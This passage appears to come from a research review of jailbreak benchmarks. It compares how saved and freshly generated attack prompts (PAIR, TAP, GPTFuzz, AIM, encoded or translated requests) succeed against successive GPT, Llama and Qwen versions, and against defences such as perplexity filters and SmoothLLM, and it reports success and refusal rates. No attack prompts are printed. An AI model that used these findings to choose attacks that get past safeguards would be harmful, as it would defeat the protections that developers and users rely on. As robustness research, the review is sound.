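MLCommons, an industry consortium, withheld the prompts, templates and code for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), both to limit misuse and to make it harder to tune a model to the test. Approved auditors can examine the evidence, but outsiders can't replay the attacks. Across the eight open-weight models tested, the attacks raised the average share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%.

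Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including evaluator errors and models failing to understand the altered request. They also suggest that the models may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. If so, a low replay score on such a model would be weak evidence of how it handles attacks that look different.

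*SoK* (2025) introduces a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, far more than JailbreakBench holds. For measuring how prompts lose effectiveness over time, the collection's size is less useful than its separate set of test results, which are linked to the original prompts by permanent identifiers. Testers could use these links to add a result for the same prompt each time a new model came out.

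### Replays against added defences

Most existing replays use the original model with a defence added. Chao and colleagues tested five defences by sending each model's saved PAIR prompts back to that model, again with Llama 3 as the judge.

| Defence | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original attack) | 69% | 71% | 34% |
| Perplexity filter | 69% | 17% | 30% |
| Removing non-dictionary words | 61% | 18% | 25% |
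| SmoothLLM | 55% | 5% | 19% |
| Synonym substitution | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 2% | 1% |

SmoothLLM tests ten copies of the prompt with some characters randomly swapped. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and has Llama Guard inspect what remains. The replays seem to have included prompts that originally failed, because PAIR had no successes on the undefended Llama 2, yet one Llama 2 prompt succeeded after non-dictionary words were removed.

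Synonym substitution gives the clearest evidence of how fragile a saved prompt can be. It gives each word a 5% chance of being replaced with a synonym, yet success on Vicuna fell from 69% to 22%. Some substitutions may have garbled the request. But if changing about one word in 20 can defeat most prompts on an unchanged model, many prompts could also fail on a successor without any deliberate patch.

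In the GPT-3.5 column, a perplexity filter cut PAIR's success rate from 71% to 17%, which is odd because such a filter should let PAIR's ordinary prose through. It blocked none of the successes on Vicuna and few on GPT-4, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also found that a perplexity filter completely failed against PAIR. Removing non-dictionary words, a quite different defense, cut success on GPT-3.5 to almost the same rate.

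The prompts written for GPT-3.5 may have been stranger than those written for Vicuna. A simpler explanation is that most of the GPT-3.5 prompts had stopped working, even without a filter, by the time the defences were tested. Running them on undefended GPT-3.5 at the same time would have settled the question, but the paper reports no such control.

GCG's results make a change in GPT-3.5 more plausible. Chao and colleagues report in an appendix that GCG's success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5% after they released the prompts, which they say was probably due to safety patches. The appendix dates the evaluation to 5 June 2024. GPT-4's rate was already 4%, so the fall must have been mainly on GPT-3.5, which started at 47%. The target was a pinned version, so either the model behind the name changed or OpenAI altered something around it.

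If there was such a change, it did not stop every old prompt. Prompts from the random-search attack still succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-3.5 behind the perplexity filter, down from 93%. This looks more like a patch against some kinds of prompt than a general gain in robustness, but the evidence is circumstantial because the control is missing.

Later defence studies often run new attacks as well. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* first tests prompts saved from attacks on an undefended model, then runs PAIR directly against the defended one. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that a small trained add-on reduced PAIR's success rate to zero on versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3. That experiment used a sample of JailbreakBench's requests but seems to have generated its own PAIR prompts, so it doesn't show how well the archived ones work.

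### Retired models

A tester who wanted to fill the gap today could no longer run the full control. OpenAI's standard API accepts no requests for models that have been shut down, and OpenAI was due to shut down the archive's versions of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by October 2026. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, but its *model retirements* page listed 11 November 2025 as the retirement date for the same GPT-3.5 version and recommended gpt-4.1-mini as the replacement.

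These two models account for 105 of PAIR's 174 working prompts. The other 69 came from Vicuna, the only source model that anyone can still run. Without the control, results for the GPT-3.5 prompts could be compared with either of two very different baselines. If 15 of the 71 worked on a successor, that would be a steep fall from the recorded 71%, but almost no fall from the 17% seen behind the perplexity filter.

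Other collections of saved prompts have the same problem. Mehrotra and colleagues found 42 of their TAP prompts on gpt-4-1106-preview, which also shut down on 26 March 2026, according to a customer's comment on OpenAI's forum post *Deprecation notice*. The customer added that OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns still gave October as the date.

Model retirement also disrupts comparisons between attacks. *AJF* (2025) proposes a jailbreak method that adapts to how well the target model understands disguised text. The paper used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one comparison because the GPT-4 version in earlier studies was no longer accessible, so its results on those models can't be compared directly with the older GPT-4 figures.

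### Rebuilding the attacks instead

An archive also misses attacks invented after its prompts were saved. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead turned 30 published attacks into programs that can run against any new model. Of these attacks, 26 date from May 2024 or later, after the first version of JailbreakBench. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues say that the gap in a benchmark that isn't updated grows with every new paper.

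Jailbreak Foundry uses language models to program each attack. One model reads the paper and writes a detailed plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan and, where available, the original researchers' code. The second and third repeat their steps until the third accepts the code or they reach a fixed limit. This took 28 minutes per attack on average.

Fang and colleagues then ran each program to generate new attacks rather than replaying old ones. They used the settings from the program's paper, including the same requests, target model and, where feasible, judge.

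| Attack and target | Published rate | Re-run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 62% | 64% | +2 |
| TAP on GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | −8 |
| SATA-MLM on GPT-4o (largest rise) | 68% | 88% | +20 |
| ISA on GPT-4.1 (largest fall) | 72% | 56% | −16 |

Across all 30 attacks, the re-runs averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published rates. Individual attacks differed more, typically by 5.7 points in either direction. TAP's 8-point drop could still be due to chance if the re-run used 50 requests, as the original did.

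The procedure also partly explains why the average was so close to the published rates. When a program scored more than 10 points below the published rate, Fang and colleagues had another model look for mistakes and improve it, but they made no similar correction when a program scored too high. They repaired six attacks this way, and without those repairs the average would have been slightly below the published rates.

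The rebuilt PAIR's 64% on GPT-4 is close to the older 62% on AdvBench. It does not reproduce the archive's 34%, which comes from JailbreakBench's requests and a different judge. Because a rebuilt PAIR can perform about as well as the original, there is some assurance that a lower score on a newer model would not come only from faulty code.

Papers often leave out details that affect an attack's success rate. Fang and colleagues compared implementations of five attacks built from the papers alone with implementations that also used the official code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. A tester who rebuilds an attack from its description could therefore mistake the effect of a missing detail for a gain in the model's robustness. Testing a saved prompt avoids this problem because the tester doesn't have to rebuild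 the attack.

The benefit of newer attacks is clearest on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with the GPT-6 models. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against it and nine other models, using requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. TAP never succeeded on GPT-5.1, but JAIL-CON-CIT, an attack published in October 2025, succeeded on 94% of requests. A tester who used only TAP would have badly overestimated the model's robustness.

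GPT-5.1 was more resistant to some kinds of older attack than others. AIR, from October 2024, succeeded on 78% of requests. Attacks that use the target's replies to refine their prompts, including PAIR and TAP, had an average success rate of 71.5% on GPT-4 but only 26.8% on GPT-5.1. Attacks that generate many separate variations and keep any that work averaged 45.0% on GPT-4 and 50.9% on GPT-5.1.

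This pattern fits a defence that works well against attacker loops but gives little protection against repeated independent attempts. However, the groups contained only six and five attacks, and each attack ran with its paper's default settings, mostly chosen for older models. A loop adjusted for GPT-5.1 might do better than TAP, which scored zero.

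## Seven months of repeated tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Repeating the same test on a fixed schedule avoids many of the differences between studies that make published success rates hard to compare. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve jailbreak attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from 19 January to 30 August 2024, for a total of 17 rounds. Four weeks after the testing began, OpenAI replaced the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo.

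All twelve attacks need only the ability to send messages and read replies. Three are the most popular hand-written prompts on Jailbreak Chat. Four disguise the request, for example by encoding it or translating it into Zulu. The other five are PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzz (which makes random changes to hand-written jailbreaks), MasterKey (which has a language model rewrite them) and LAA, the template with random search that broke Llama 2 in JailbreakBench.

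Chu and colleagues wrote or collected 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from five companies' usage policies. PAIR had up to 50 attempts per question, in 10 streams of 5 rounds. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, counted a success only if the reply went beyond restating the question, answered it as the attacker wanted and contained some of the requested content. Its verdicts matched human labels on 94.8% of 640 replies, compared with 75.6% for phrase matching, though later researchers have criticised the judge.

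### The version change in February 2024

According to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates*, published in January 2024, customers using the alias gpt-3.5-turbo would move automatically from version 0613 to version 0125. The improvements OpenAI named were more accurate formatting and a bug fix, not resistance to jailbreaks. The alias never pointed to the version in between, 1106, because OpenAI dropped that plan after problems with the model, according to a reply in the forum thread *Did gpt-3.5-turbo ever point to gpt-3.5-turbo-1106?*

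The alias moved to the new version on 16 February. The next day, a customer reported on OpenAI's community forum that the model suddenly handled a summarising task differently. The customer went back to the old version.

Chu and colleagues saw a turning point on the same date. Every attack except PAIR trended downwards on GPT-3.5. The new version largely stopped the hand-written prompts and most of the disguises, while GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP stayed fairly stable. The GPT-4 alias pointed to version 0613 throughout, and only a hand-written prompt and Base64, a standard text encoding, declined slightly on it.

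The GPT-4 results work as a control. If the judge had become stricter in February, success should have fallen on both models, not just GPT-3.5. The new version of GPT-3.5 is therefore the likely cause of the fall.

However, the evidence from before the change is limited, because only two rounds took place before 16 February. The papers introducing DrAttack (one of the disguises) and LAA came out after that date, so a before-and-after comparison is doubtful for those two attacks. Customers could still call version 0613 by its pinned name, and running it alongside the new version would have given a better control. Later studies compared the pinned versions of GPT-3.5 directly.

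Smaller changes continued after February. Chu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept adjusting the models without announcing it, but chance could also explain these changes. With 160 questions and a success rate near 50%, the standard error in a single round is about 4 percentage points.

The version change also affects how to read the paper's main results. In those results, AIM, one of the hand-written prompts that the February update largely stopped, has a 99% success rate on GPT-3.5. That rate probably comes from version 0613, and the other GPT-3.5 rates may too, but Chu and colleagues give only the alias for their main tests. A reader in 2025 could easily have assumed the results described the current GPT-3.5.

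### Did the test use old prompts or new ones?

Chu and colleagues describe "testing the attacks biweekly" without saying whether they replayed saved prompts or ran each attack again from the start. The choice makes no difference for half of the attacks, because the three hand-written prompts, Base64, the Zulu translation and a fixed combination of tricks turn a given question into much the same prompt every time. It matters for PAIR and TAP, which write new prompts on each run.

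The repeated tests seem more likely to have used fresh attacks than saved prompts, though the evidence isn't conclusive. The paper's general setup runs each attack separately against each target, and Chu and colleagues call their replays "transfer attacks". Rerunning the attacks was also feasible, since one full run of PAIR and TAP against both models took about 40 hours. GPTFuzz's results are weaker evidence. It builds on hand-written jailbreaks, so its saved prompts might have failed when those jailbreaks did in February, but its success rate held up.

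If Chu and colleagues ran new attacks on each version, the February update looks like a patch that stopped well-known prompts but left attacker loops about as successful as before. If they replayed saved prompts, then PAIR's prompts worked almost as well after the update. A new attack would then probably have done at least as well, because the old weaknesses were still there. Neither reading suggests that GPT-3.5 became much harder for PAIR to jailbreak, but only a replay would show how long PAIR's prompts last.

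If new attacks were generated for each test, the attacker model may have changed too, because PAIR and TAP both used gpt-3.5-turbo as the attacker. If Chu and colleagues called it by its alias, it changed on the same day as the target. This could have affected the results, since PAIR's success rate changed with the attacker in Chao and colleagues' trials. The stable results on GPT-4 suggest the effect was small, because the same change of attacker would have affected those runs too.

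### Vicuna prompts on eight other models

Chu and colleagues also ran an experiment that was definitely a replay. They took the prompts each attack had produced against Vicuna, this time the 7-billion-parameter version, and sent them to eight other models. The table compares these replays with fresh attacks and the direct-request baseline.

| Target | Direct request | PAIR replay | Fresh PAIR | TAP replay | Fresh TAP |
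|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 6B | 38% | 44% | 54% | 56% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 24% | 48% | 34% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 27% | 46% | 35% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 43% | 62% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 40% | 80% | 63% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 61% | 92% | 66% | 76% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 56% | 78% | 73% | 74% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 63% | 54% | 64% |

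The rates appear to cover all 160 questions, including those where the attack had failed against Vicuna, so replays and fresh attacks can be compared.

PAIR's saved prompts succeeded 40% of the time on average, no more often than asking the questions plainly. On GPT-4 they succeeded 40% of the time against a baseline of 38%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A fresh PAIR attack on GPT-4 succeeded on 80% of questions, twice the rate of the saved prompts. A tester who only replayed the saved prompts would have wrongly concluded that PAIR was useless against GPT-4.

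The three Llama models were more resistant. Fresh PAIR attacks succeeded on 48% of questions to Llama 2, 46% to Llama 3 and 41% to Llama 3.1. Replays succeeded on 24%, 27% and 28%, respectively. The fresh rate fell slightly with each release and the replay rate rose slightly, but both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

LAA had the widest gap of all on Llama 2, where fresh attacks succeeded 88% of the time and replays 21%. Part of that gap arises because fresh LAA attacks use a template chosen for the target model, where one exists. But on GPT-3.5, LAA's Vicuna prompts succeeded 99% of the time.

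Chu and colleagues' results allow a cleaner comparison of PAIR and TAP than Mehrotra and colleagues' tables, where TAP usually started with more working prompts. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 76% of Chu and colleagues' questions and TAP on 74%, but TAP's prompts then did much better on GPT-3.5 (73% vs. PAIR's 43%) and GPT-4 (63% vs. 40%). The number of working prompts can't explain this difference. TAP's filter for off-topic prompts may help, since a prompt that stays close to the original question is more likely to get a relevant answer from another model, but Chu and colleagues did not test this.

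Llama 2 also looks far less resistant to jailbreaks than in the earlier experiments, where fresh PAIR attacks succeeded on at most 4% of requests. Much of the difference comes from the questions, because Llama 2 answered 31% of them without any jailbreak.

### Questions that models answer anyway

A baseline of 40% is very high. GPT-3.5 complied with 44% of these questions, compared with 1.8% of Zou and colleagues' requests.

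Six of the 16 categories account for most of this: adult content, political campaigning, impersonation, unlicensed professional advice, decisions affecting people's well-being (such as housing and employment), and failing to disclose the use of AI. Company policies restrict these uses, but models answered between 78% and 94% of the questions when asked plainly. The rate was 3% for illegal activities and 8% for terrorist content. Chu and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during safety training paid less attention to categories that seem less harmful, or that developers chose to keep their models useful in those categories.

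Across all nine attacks whose saved prompts Chu and colleagues replayed, the average success rate rose from 14% to 29% in the ten stricter categories of questions and fell from 86% to 70% in the six mild ones. The overall average rose only slightly, from 40% to 44%.

The paper's category results allow the same split for PAIR's saved prompts on the four smaller open models.

| Target | Strict categories, asked plainly | Strict, PAIR replay | Mild categories, asked plainly | Mild, PAIR replay |
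|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 14% | 29% | 77% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 1% | 12% | 80% | 45% |
| Llama 3 | 8% | 7% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 | 11% | 12% | 85% | 56% |

On Llama 2, the saved prompts transferred to some extent, getting answers to about 12 of the 100 strict questions, compared with one for plain requests. The overall rate does not reflect this improvement, because it fell from 31% to 24%. On Llama 3 and 3.1, the saved prompts made no measurable difference on the strict questions.

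Fresh PAIR attacks on Llama 3.1 show the same effect. In the strict categories, they succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 11% for plain requests and 12% for replays. This difference barely shows in the overall success rates, which were 41% for fresh attacks and 39% for the baseline. PAIR could still find weaknesses in Llama 3.1 that its Vicuna prompts did not exploit.

The mild questions also weaken the seven-month test. They make up 60 of the 160 questions, and Chu and colleagues report only overall success rates over time. PAIR's overall rate on GPT-3.5 could have stayed level while its rate on the strict questions fell, if the new version had become more willing to answer the mild ones.

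### When a jailbreak does worse than asking plainly

Adding a jailbreak can make a model refuse a question it would otherwise answer. This is clearest with hand-written prompts such as AIM. Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when asked plainly, but none when the same questions came with AIM. Chu and colleagues infer that Meta trained the model to recognise such prompts and refuse whatever they contain.

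Disguised requests can succeed less often than the baseline because the model fails to decode them. Vicuna answered 52% of the questions in plain English but only 15% in Base64.

Neither explanation fits PAIR as well. Its prompts are ordinary prose and vary from one question to the next, which makes them harder to recognise than a well-known template. Chu and colleagues found that Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreaks, cut AIM's average success rate from 62% to zero but PAIR's only from 64% to 56%. PAIR's rewriting may instead make a mild question sound more sinister, or change it so much that the reply no longer answers the original. Llama 2 answered all ten impersonation questions when asked plainly, nine with TAP's prompts, and none with PAIR's saved prompts.

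Subtracting the baseline from the replay rate doesn't solve the problem. For PAIR's prompts on Llama 2, it gives minus 7 percentage points, as if the saved prompts had made the model safer. But an attacker could ask plainly first and use the saved prompt only after a refusal. Counting the better of the two methods in each category, that attacker would get at least 60 answers out of 160, or 38%, compared with 31% from plain requests alone.

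## PAIR and TAP across successive GPT, Llama and Qwen versions

Because Chu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 through its alias, their seven-month test missed version 1106, which OpenAI released between 0613 and 0125. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) instead requested each dated version by name. They tested GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP on ten versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 13 of Meta's Llama models and ten of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newest is Qwen3, from 2025, so none is current.

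Three researchers worked on both studies. Liu and colleagues reused Chu and colleagues' forbidden questions and their instructions for the GPT-4 judge. They allowed replies of up to 512 tokens and averaged results over three runs. They set the temperature to zero for OpenAI's models and kept a default of 0.6 for Llama and Qwen.

### Refusal scores and the drop rate

Most jailbreak studies report how often an attack succeeds, but Liu and colleagues report how often the model refuses. Their Clean Test Score (CTS) is the share of questions that a model refuses when nobody is attacking it. The Robust Test Score (RTS) is the share it refuses when the question comes with a jailbreak. Higher is safer in both cases. A third measure, the Performance Drop Rate (PDR), gives the fraction of refusals that the attack removes:

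PDR = (CTS − RTS) / CTS

A model that refuses 80% of plain questions and 40% of attacked ones has a drop rate of 0.5. A lower drop rate is supposed to mean a more robust model.

A low drop rate, meaning that an attack removes a small share of a model's refusals, is a poor sign of robustness when the model refuses few plain questions to begin with, because it has few refusals to lose. GPT-4 version 0613, from June 2023, refused 53.7% of plain questions and 50.0% of those attacked with PAIR, a drop rate of 0.07. Version 0125, from January 2024, refused 85.0% and 68.1%, a drop rate of 0.20. PAIR got answers to half of the questions from the older version and to less than a third from the newer one, even though the drop rate makes the older version look almost three times as robust. With TAP, the older version's drop rate was negative (−0.16) because it refused 62.5% of the attacked questions,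 more than it refused of the plain ones.

Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4 0613's low drop rates to its low scores. The refusal rate under attack is therefore the better basis for comparing versions.

The judge has no separate label for refusals, so a reply that fails its checks, even gibberish, presumably counts as one. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% should therefore give roughly the usual attack success rate.

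### Did every version get the same prompts?

Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether they replayed one set of saved prompts on every version or ran the attacks afresh each time. Their overview describes generating hostile inputs with separate models and then testing those inputs on each version, which would be a replay. But the two models it names, T5 and Mistral-7B, produced material for the study's other tests, on classification and false answers, so this description may not cover the jailbreak tests. They also write of using the three attacks to construct "jailbreak datasets", which suggests a fixed collection. However, they describe the attacks as using a second model to refine each prompt based on the target's outputs, which suggests fresh runs on each version. They do not report an attacker model, query limit or source model for the jailbreak prompts.

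The success rates don't settle whether PAIR's prompts were replayed or generated afresh for each model. PAIR got answers to 89% of the questions from the first version of GPT-4o, which would be high for a replay, since PAIR's saved Vicuna prompts never exceeded 61% on another model in Chu and colleagues' tests. On GPT-4 0613, however, PAIR's 50% is far below the 80% that Chu and colleagues got from a fresh attack.

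The study is better evidence of where models lost resistance than of where they gained it, because a replayed prompt that succeeds proves a weakness, while one that fails may do so only because of its old wording.

### OpenAI's versions

The table gives the share of questions that each OpenAI version refused.

| Version | Plain questions | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 (0613) | 71% | 14% | 25% | 29% |
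| GPT-3.5, November 2023 (1106) | 100% | 56% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 (0125) | 98% | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 (0613) | 54% | 21% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 (1106) | 91% | 34% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 (0125) | 85% | 54% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 (0409) | 69% | 14% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (0513) | 54% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (0806) | 68% | 46% | 22% | 28% |
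| GPT-4o, November 2024 (1120) | 72% | 55% | 23% | 35% |

Version 1106 of GPT-3.5 was the most resistant. Less than three months later, version 0125 had lost most of the improvement against GPTFuzz and all of it against PAIR and TAP. With 160 questions, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 13-point loss against PAIR is probably real, while the 10-point loss against TAP is less certain.

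Among the GPT-4 versions, 0125 resisted PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz best. Its successor, the April 2024 version, refused 14% of the questions attacked with GPTFuzz, compared with 54% for 0125 and 21% for the original version. Refusals under PAIR and TAP fell by only 5 and 7 percentage points, which could be chance. Version 0125 may have been better than its successor at recognising the handwritten jailbreaks that GPTFuzz alters, but OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm this.

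Successive versions of GPT-4o resisted jailbreaks better, though resistance to PAIR hardly improved after August. Liu and colleagues had expected an improvement because jailbreaks were so prominent in 2024 that OpenAI was bound to work on them. Between the first and last versions, refusals rose by 33 points under GPTFuzz but by only 12 under PAIR and 14 under TAP. OpenAI may have concentrated on familiar templates. Another possible explanation, if the prompts were replays, is that GPTFuzz's saved prompts lost effectiveness faster.

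The largest drop in refusals came between product lines. GPT-4's April 2024 version refused 63% of the questions attacked with PAIR, while GPT-4o, released a month later, refused 11%. The last GPT-4o version refused only 23%. Mehrotra and colleagues' fresh PAIR attacks also succeeded far more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4 Turbo. Switching from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o in mid-2024 therefore reduced resistance to PAIR far more than later updates restored it. Liu and colleagues examine each line separately and give this drop little attention.

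The PAIR experiments and the JailbreakBench archive both used GPT-3.5 version 1106 and GPT-4 version 0125, the most resistant versions of their lines in this study. If a later test finds that PAIR succeeds more often on a neighbouring version, that might be because the versions tested earlier were unusually resistant, not because PAIR has improved.

### Llama

Liu and colleagues tested Llama base models, which have learned only to continue text, and chat and instruct models, which Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The table shows refusals for the chat and instruct models.

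| Model | Plain questions | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 100% | 76% | 43% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 97% | 68% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 100% | 68% | 54% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 100% | 65% | 43% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B instruct | 91% | 68% | 50% | 47% |

Whether Llama 3 was an improvement depends on the attack and the size of the model. The small Llama 3 refused more often than its predecessor under PAIR and TAP but less often under GPTFuzz. The large model did better than its predecessor under PAIR, worse under TAP and about the same under GPTFuzz. Only the small model's gains against PAIR and TAP exceed two standard errors.

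Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Llama 3 generation, the 70B model refused 47% of the questions attacked with TAP, compared with 68% for the 8B model. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may offer a larger attack surface, but their conclusion that larger models consistently refuse less is too strong. Among the Llama 2 chat models, the 13B version resisted PAIR and TAP best, while the 7B version resisted GPTFuzz best.

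The base models' scores are much harder to interpret. The base version of Llama 2 7B refused 89% of the questions attacked with PAIR, while the chat version refused 43%. The base model probably often failed to produce a usable answer, and the judge's failing grade was counted as a refusal. Otherwise, these figures would mean that Meta's safety training made the model far easier to jailbreak. This would also explain why the original Llama models, which had no safety training, were counted as refusing at least 97% of plain questions.

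Some of the paper's conclusions about Llama depend on these base models. The paper also states in its text that the base version of Llama 3 70B has the highest refusal rate in its size class against every attack, but in its results that model has the lowest: 41% under GPTFuzz, 18% under PAIR and 29% under TAP. The drop rates are consistent with these low figures, so the mistake is probably in the text.

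### Qwen

All ten Qwen models had some training to follow instructions, so their scores are easier to compare.

| Model | Plain questions | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 25% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31% | 14% | 17% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 14% | 18% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 63% | 23% | 18% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
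| Qwen3 32B | 86% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 22% | 9% | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen2 72B | 69% | 17% | 16% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92% | 24% | 15% | 21% |

Refusals of direct requests rose with every generation, from 25% to 91% in the smallest models. Over the same four releases, refusals under PAIR went from 16% to 18%, a difference well within chance. Whatever Alibaba changed gave almost no protection against an attacker model that keeps refining its prompts. A tester who used only direct requests would have reported a large improvement in safety.

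The drop rate is misleading in the opposite direction. For PAIR on the smallest models, it rose from 0.35 on Qwen1.5 to 0.80 on Qwen3, which makes Qwen3 look more than twice as vulnerable, although PAIR succeeded about equally often on both. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to Qwen3's higher plain scores.

The 72B models became less resistant to PAIR and TAP across versions. Refusals fell from 35% to 15% under PAIR and from 36% to 21% under TAP, but rose from 9% to 24% under GPTFuzz. Qwen1.5 72B refused more questions under PAIR and TAP than when asked plainly, so it has the lowest drop rates in the study (−0.59 and −0.63). PAIR still got it to answer about 65% of the questions, twice PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 version 0125.

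Among the 32B models, refusals under GPTFuzz fell by about half after Qwen1.5, while refusals under PAIR and TAP changed little. Liu and colleagues infer that the developers paid too little attention to safety in these updates. The scores are compatible with that inference but don't directly show how Alibaba trained the models.

### Did resistance to jailbreaks cost version 1106 accuracy?

GPT-3.5 version 1106 resisted jailbreaks best but did badly at other tasks. Liu and colleagues also had the models classify text, such as labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, sometimes after small adversarial changes to the wording. On unaltered film-review sentences, version 1106 was right 19% of the time, compared with 87% for version 0613 and 74% for version 0125. It also did worst at choosing between a true and a false answer to a question, getting 55% right, compared with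 77% for 0613 and 69% for 0125.

They hypothesize that safety systems OpenAI added in version 1106 contributed to these failures, and they describe a general trade-off between accuracy and resistance to jailbreaks. Their source for the added systems is OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023), which announces custom versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. The new systems in the announcement review those custom versions against OpenAI's usage policies, and it describes no change to gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. It came out on 6 November 2023, the date in the version's name, but that is weak evidence that the two are connected.

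The film-review score suggests another explanation. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so 19% is too low to come from poor judgment alone. Liu and colleagues found that version 1106 often ignored the required answer format, and they allowed only one token for each classification, so many of its errors may have been badly formatted answers. Safety training could have caused this, but so could any other change to the model.

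To test the idea, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B on about 20,000 safety examples and compared it with the original.

| Test of Qwen2 7B | Original | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, plain questions | 31% | 81% |
| Refusals, GPTFuzz | 14% | 44% |
| Refusals, PAIR | 17% | 86% |
| Refusals, TAP | 16% | 91% |
| Accuracy, film reviews | 84% | 52% |
| Accuracy, matching questions | 52% | 38% |

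The second accuracy test asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy also fell on one of the three remaining classification tasks, MNLI, but it rose on the other two, where the original model had scored 5% or less. (The paper's text lists QNLI among the tasks that got worse, but its figures show QNLI improving.)

So safety training can reduce accuracy, at least in a small open model with this training set. The experiment did not test whether an equal amount of training on unrelated text would reduce accuracy, and it might have done so by a similar amount. The safety examples also come from a project that teaches models to reason about a request before answering, which would lower their scores when answers are limited to one token. The large rise in refusals under PAIR and TAP is ambiguous, like the rest of the study, because Liu and colleagues may have replayed old prompts on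 the retrained model.

OpenAI's other models don't show a consistent trade-off between jailbreak resistance and accuracy. GPT-4 version 0125 resisted jailbreaks best of the GPT-4 versions and was also the best at rejecting false answers in two of three tests. The April 2024 version that followed was less accurate on most classification tasks and no better at resisting jailbreaks. The idea that safety additions made version 1106 less accurate therefore remains a hypothesis, and outsiders can't test it directly without knowing what OpenAI changed.

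### Comparison with the seven-month test

Both studies cover the change from GPT-3.5 version 0613 to version 0125, and in both, results for PAIR and TAP changed little. Liu and colleagues measured refusals going from 25% to 23% under PAIR and staying at 29% under TAP. Chu and colleagues found both attacks fairly stable when OpenAI moved the alias in February 2024. Liu and colleagues also found that refusals under GPTFuzz rose from 14% to 25%, which is consistent with the slight downward trend in that attack's success in the seven-month test.

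The level results for PAIR and TAP do not show the gain that appeared in version 1106 and was lost in version 0125. A test that used whichever version the alias pointed to could not detect these changes.

Liu and colleagues also ran weekly tests on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 aliases from January 2024, but only with classification tasks, because repeating every attack each week would have taken too long. In the week of 12 to 19 February, GPT-3.5's accuracy abruptly fell on some tasks and rose on others, while GPT-4's barely changed. This result, from a different kind of test, supports Chu and colleagues' dating of the version change, but it adds no evidence about jailbreaks.

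Liu and colleagues did not test the handwritten prompts and disguised requests that the February update largely stopped, so they can neither confirm nor contradict that result. They used pinned versions, which allow a cleaner comparison than an alias does. The two papers agree on PAIR and TAP, but neither establishes whether the prompts were new for each version, so each paper could have tested new prompts or reused old ones.

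The two studies agree much less on absolute success rates than on trends. On GPT-4 version 0613, Liu and colleagues' refusal scores imply success rates of 50% for PAIR and 38% for TAP, while Chu and colleagues' fresh attacks succeeded 80% of the time for PAIR and 71% for TAP. Both studies used the same questions and judge instructions, so the gap may come from the origin of the prompts, the number of attempts or the version of the judge.

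The studies disagree even on how often models answer the questions without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B answered 31% of them, while Liu and colleagues report that it refused every one. For GPT-3.5, Chu and colleagues report 44%, while Liu and colleagues report 29% for version 0613 and 2% or 3% for version 0125. Since 60 of the 160 questions come from mild categories that models usually answer, near-total refusal is surprising.

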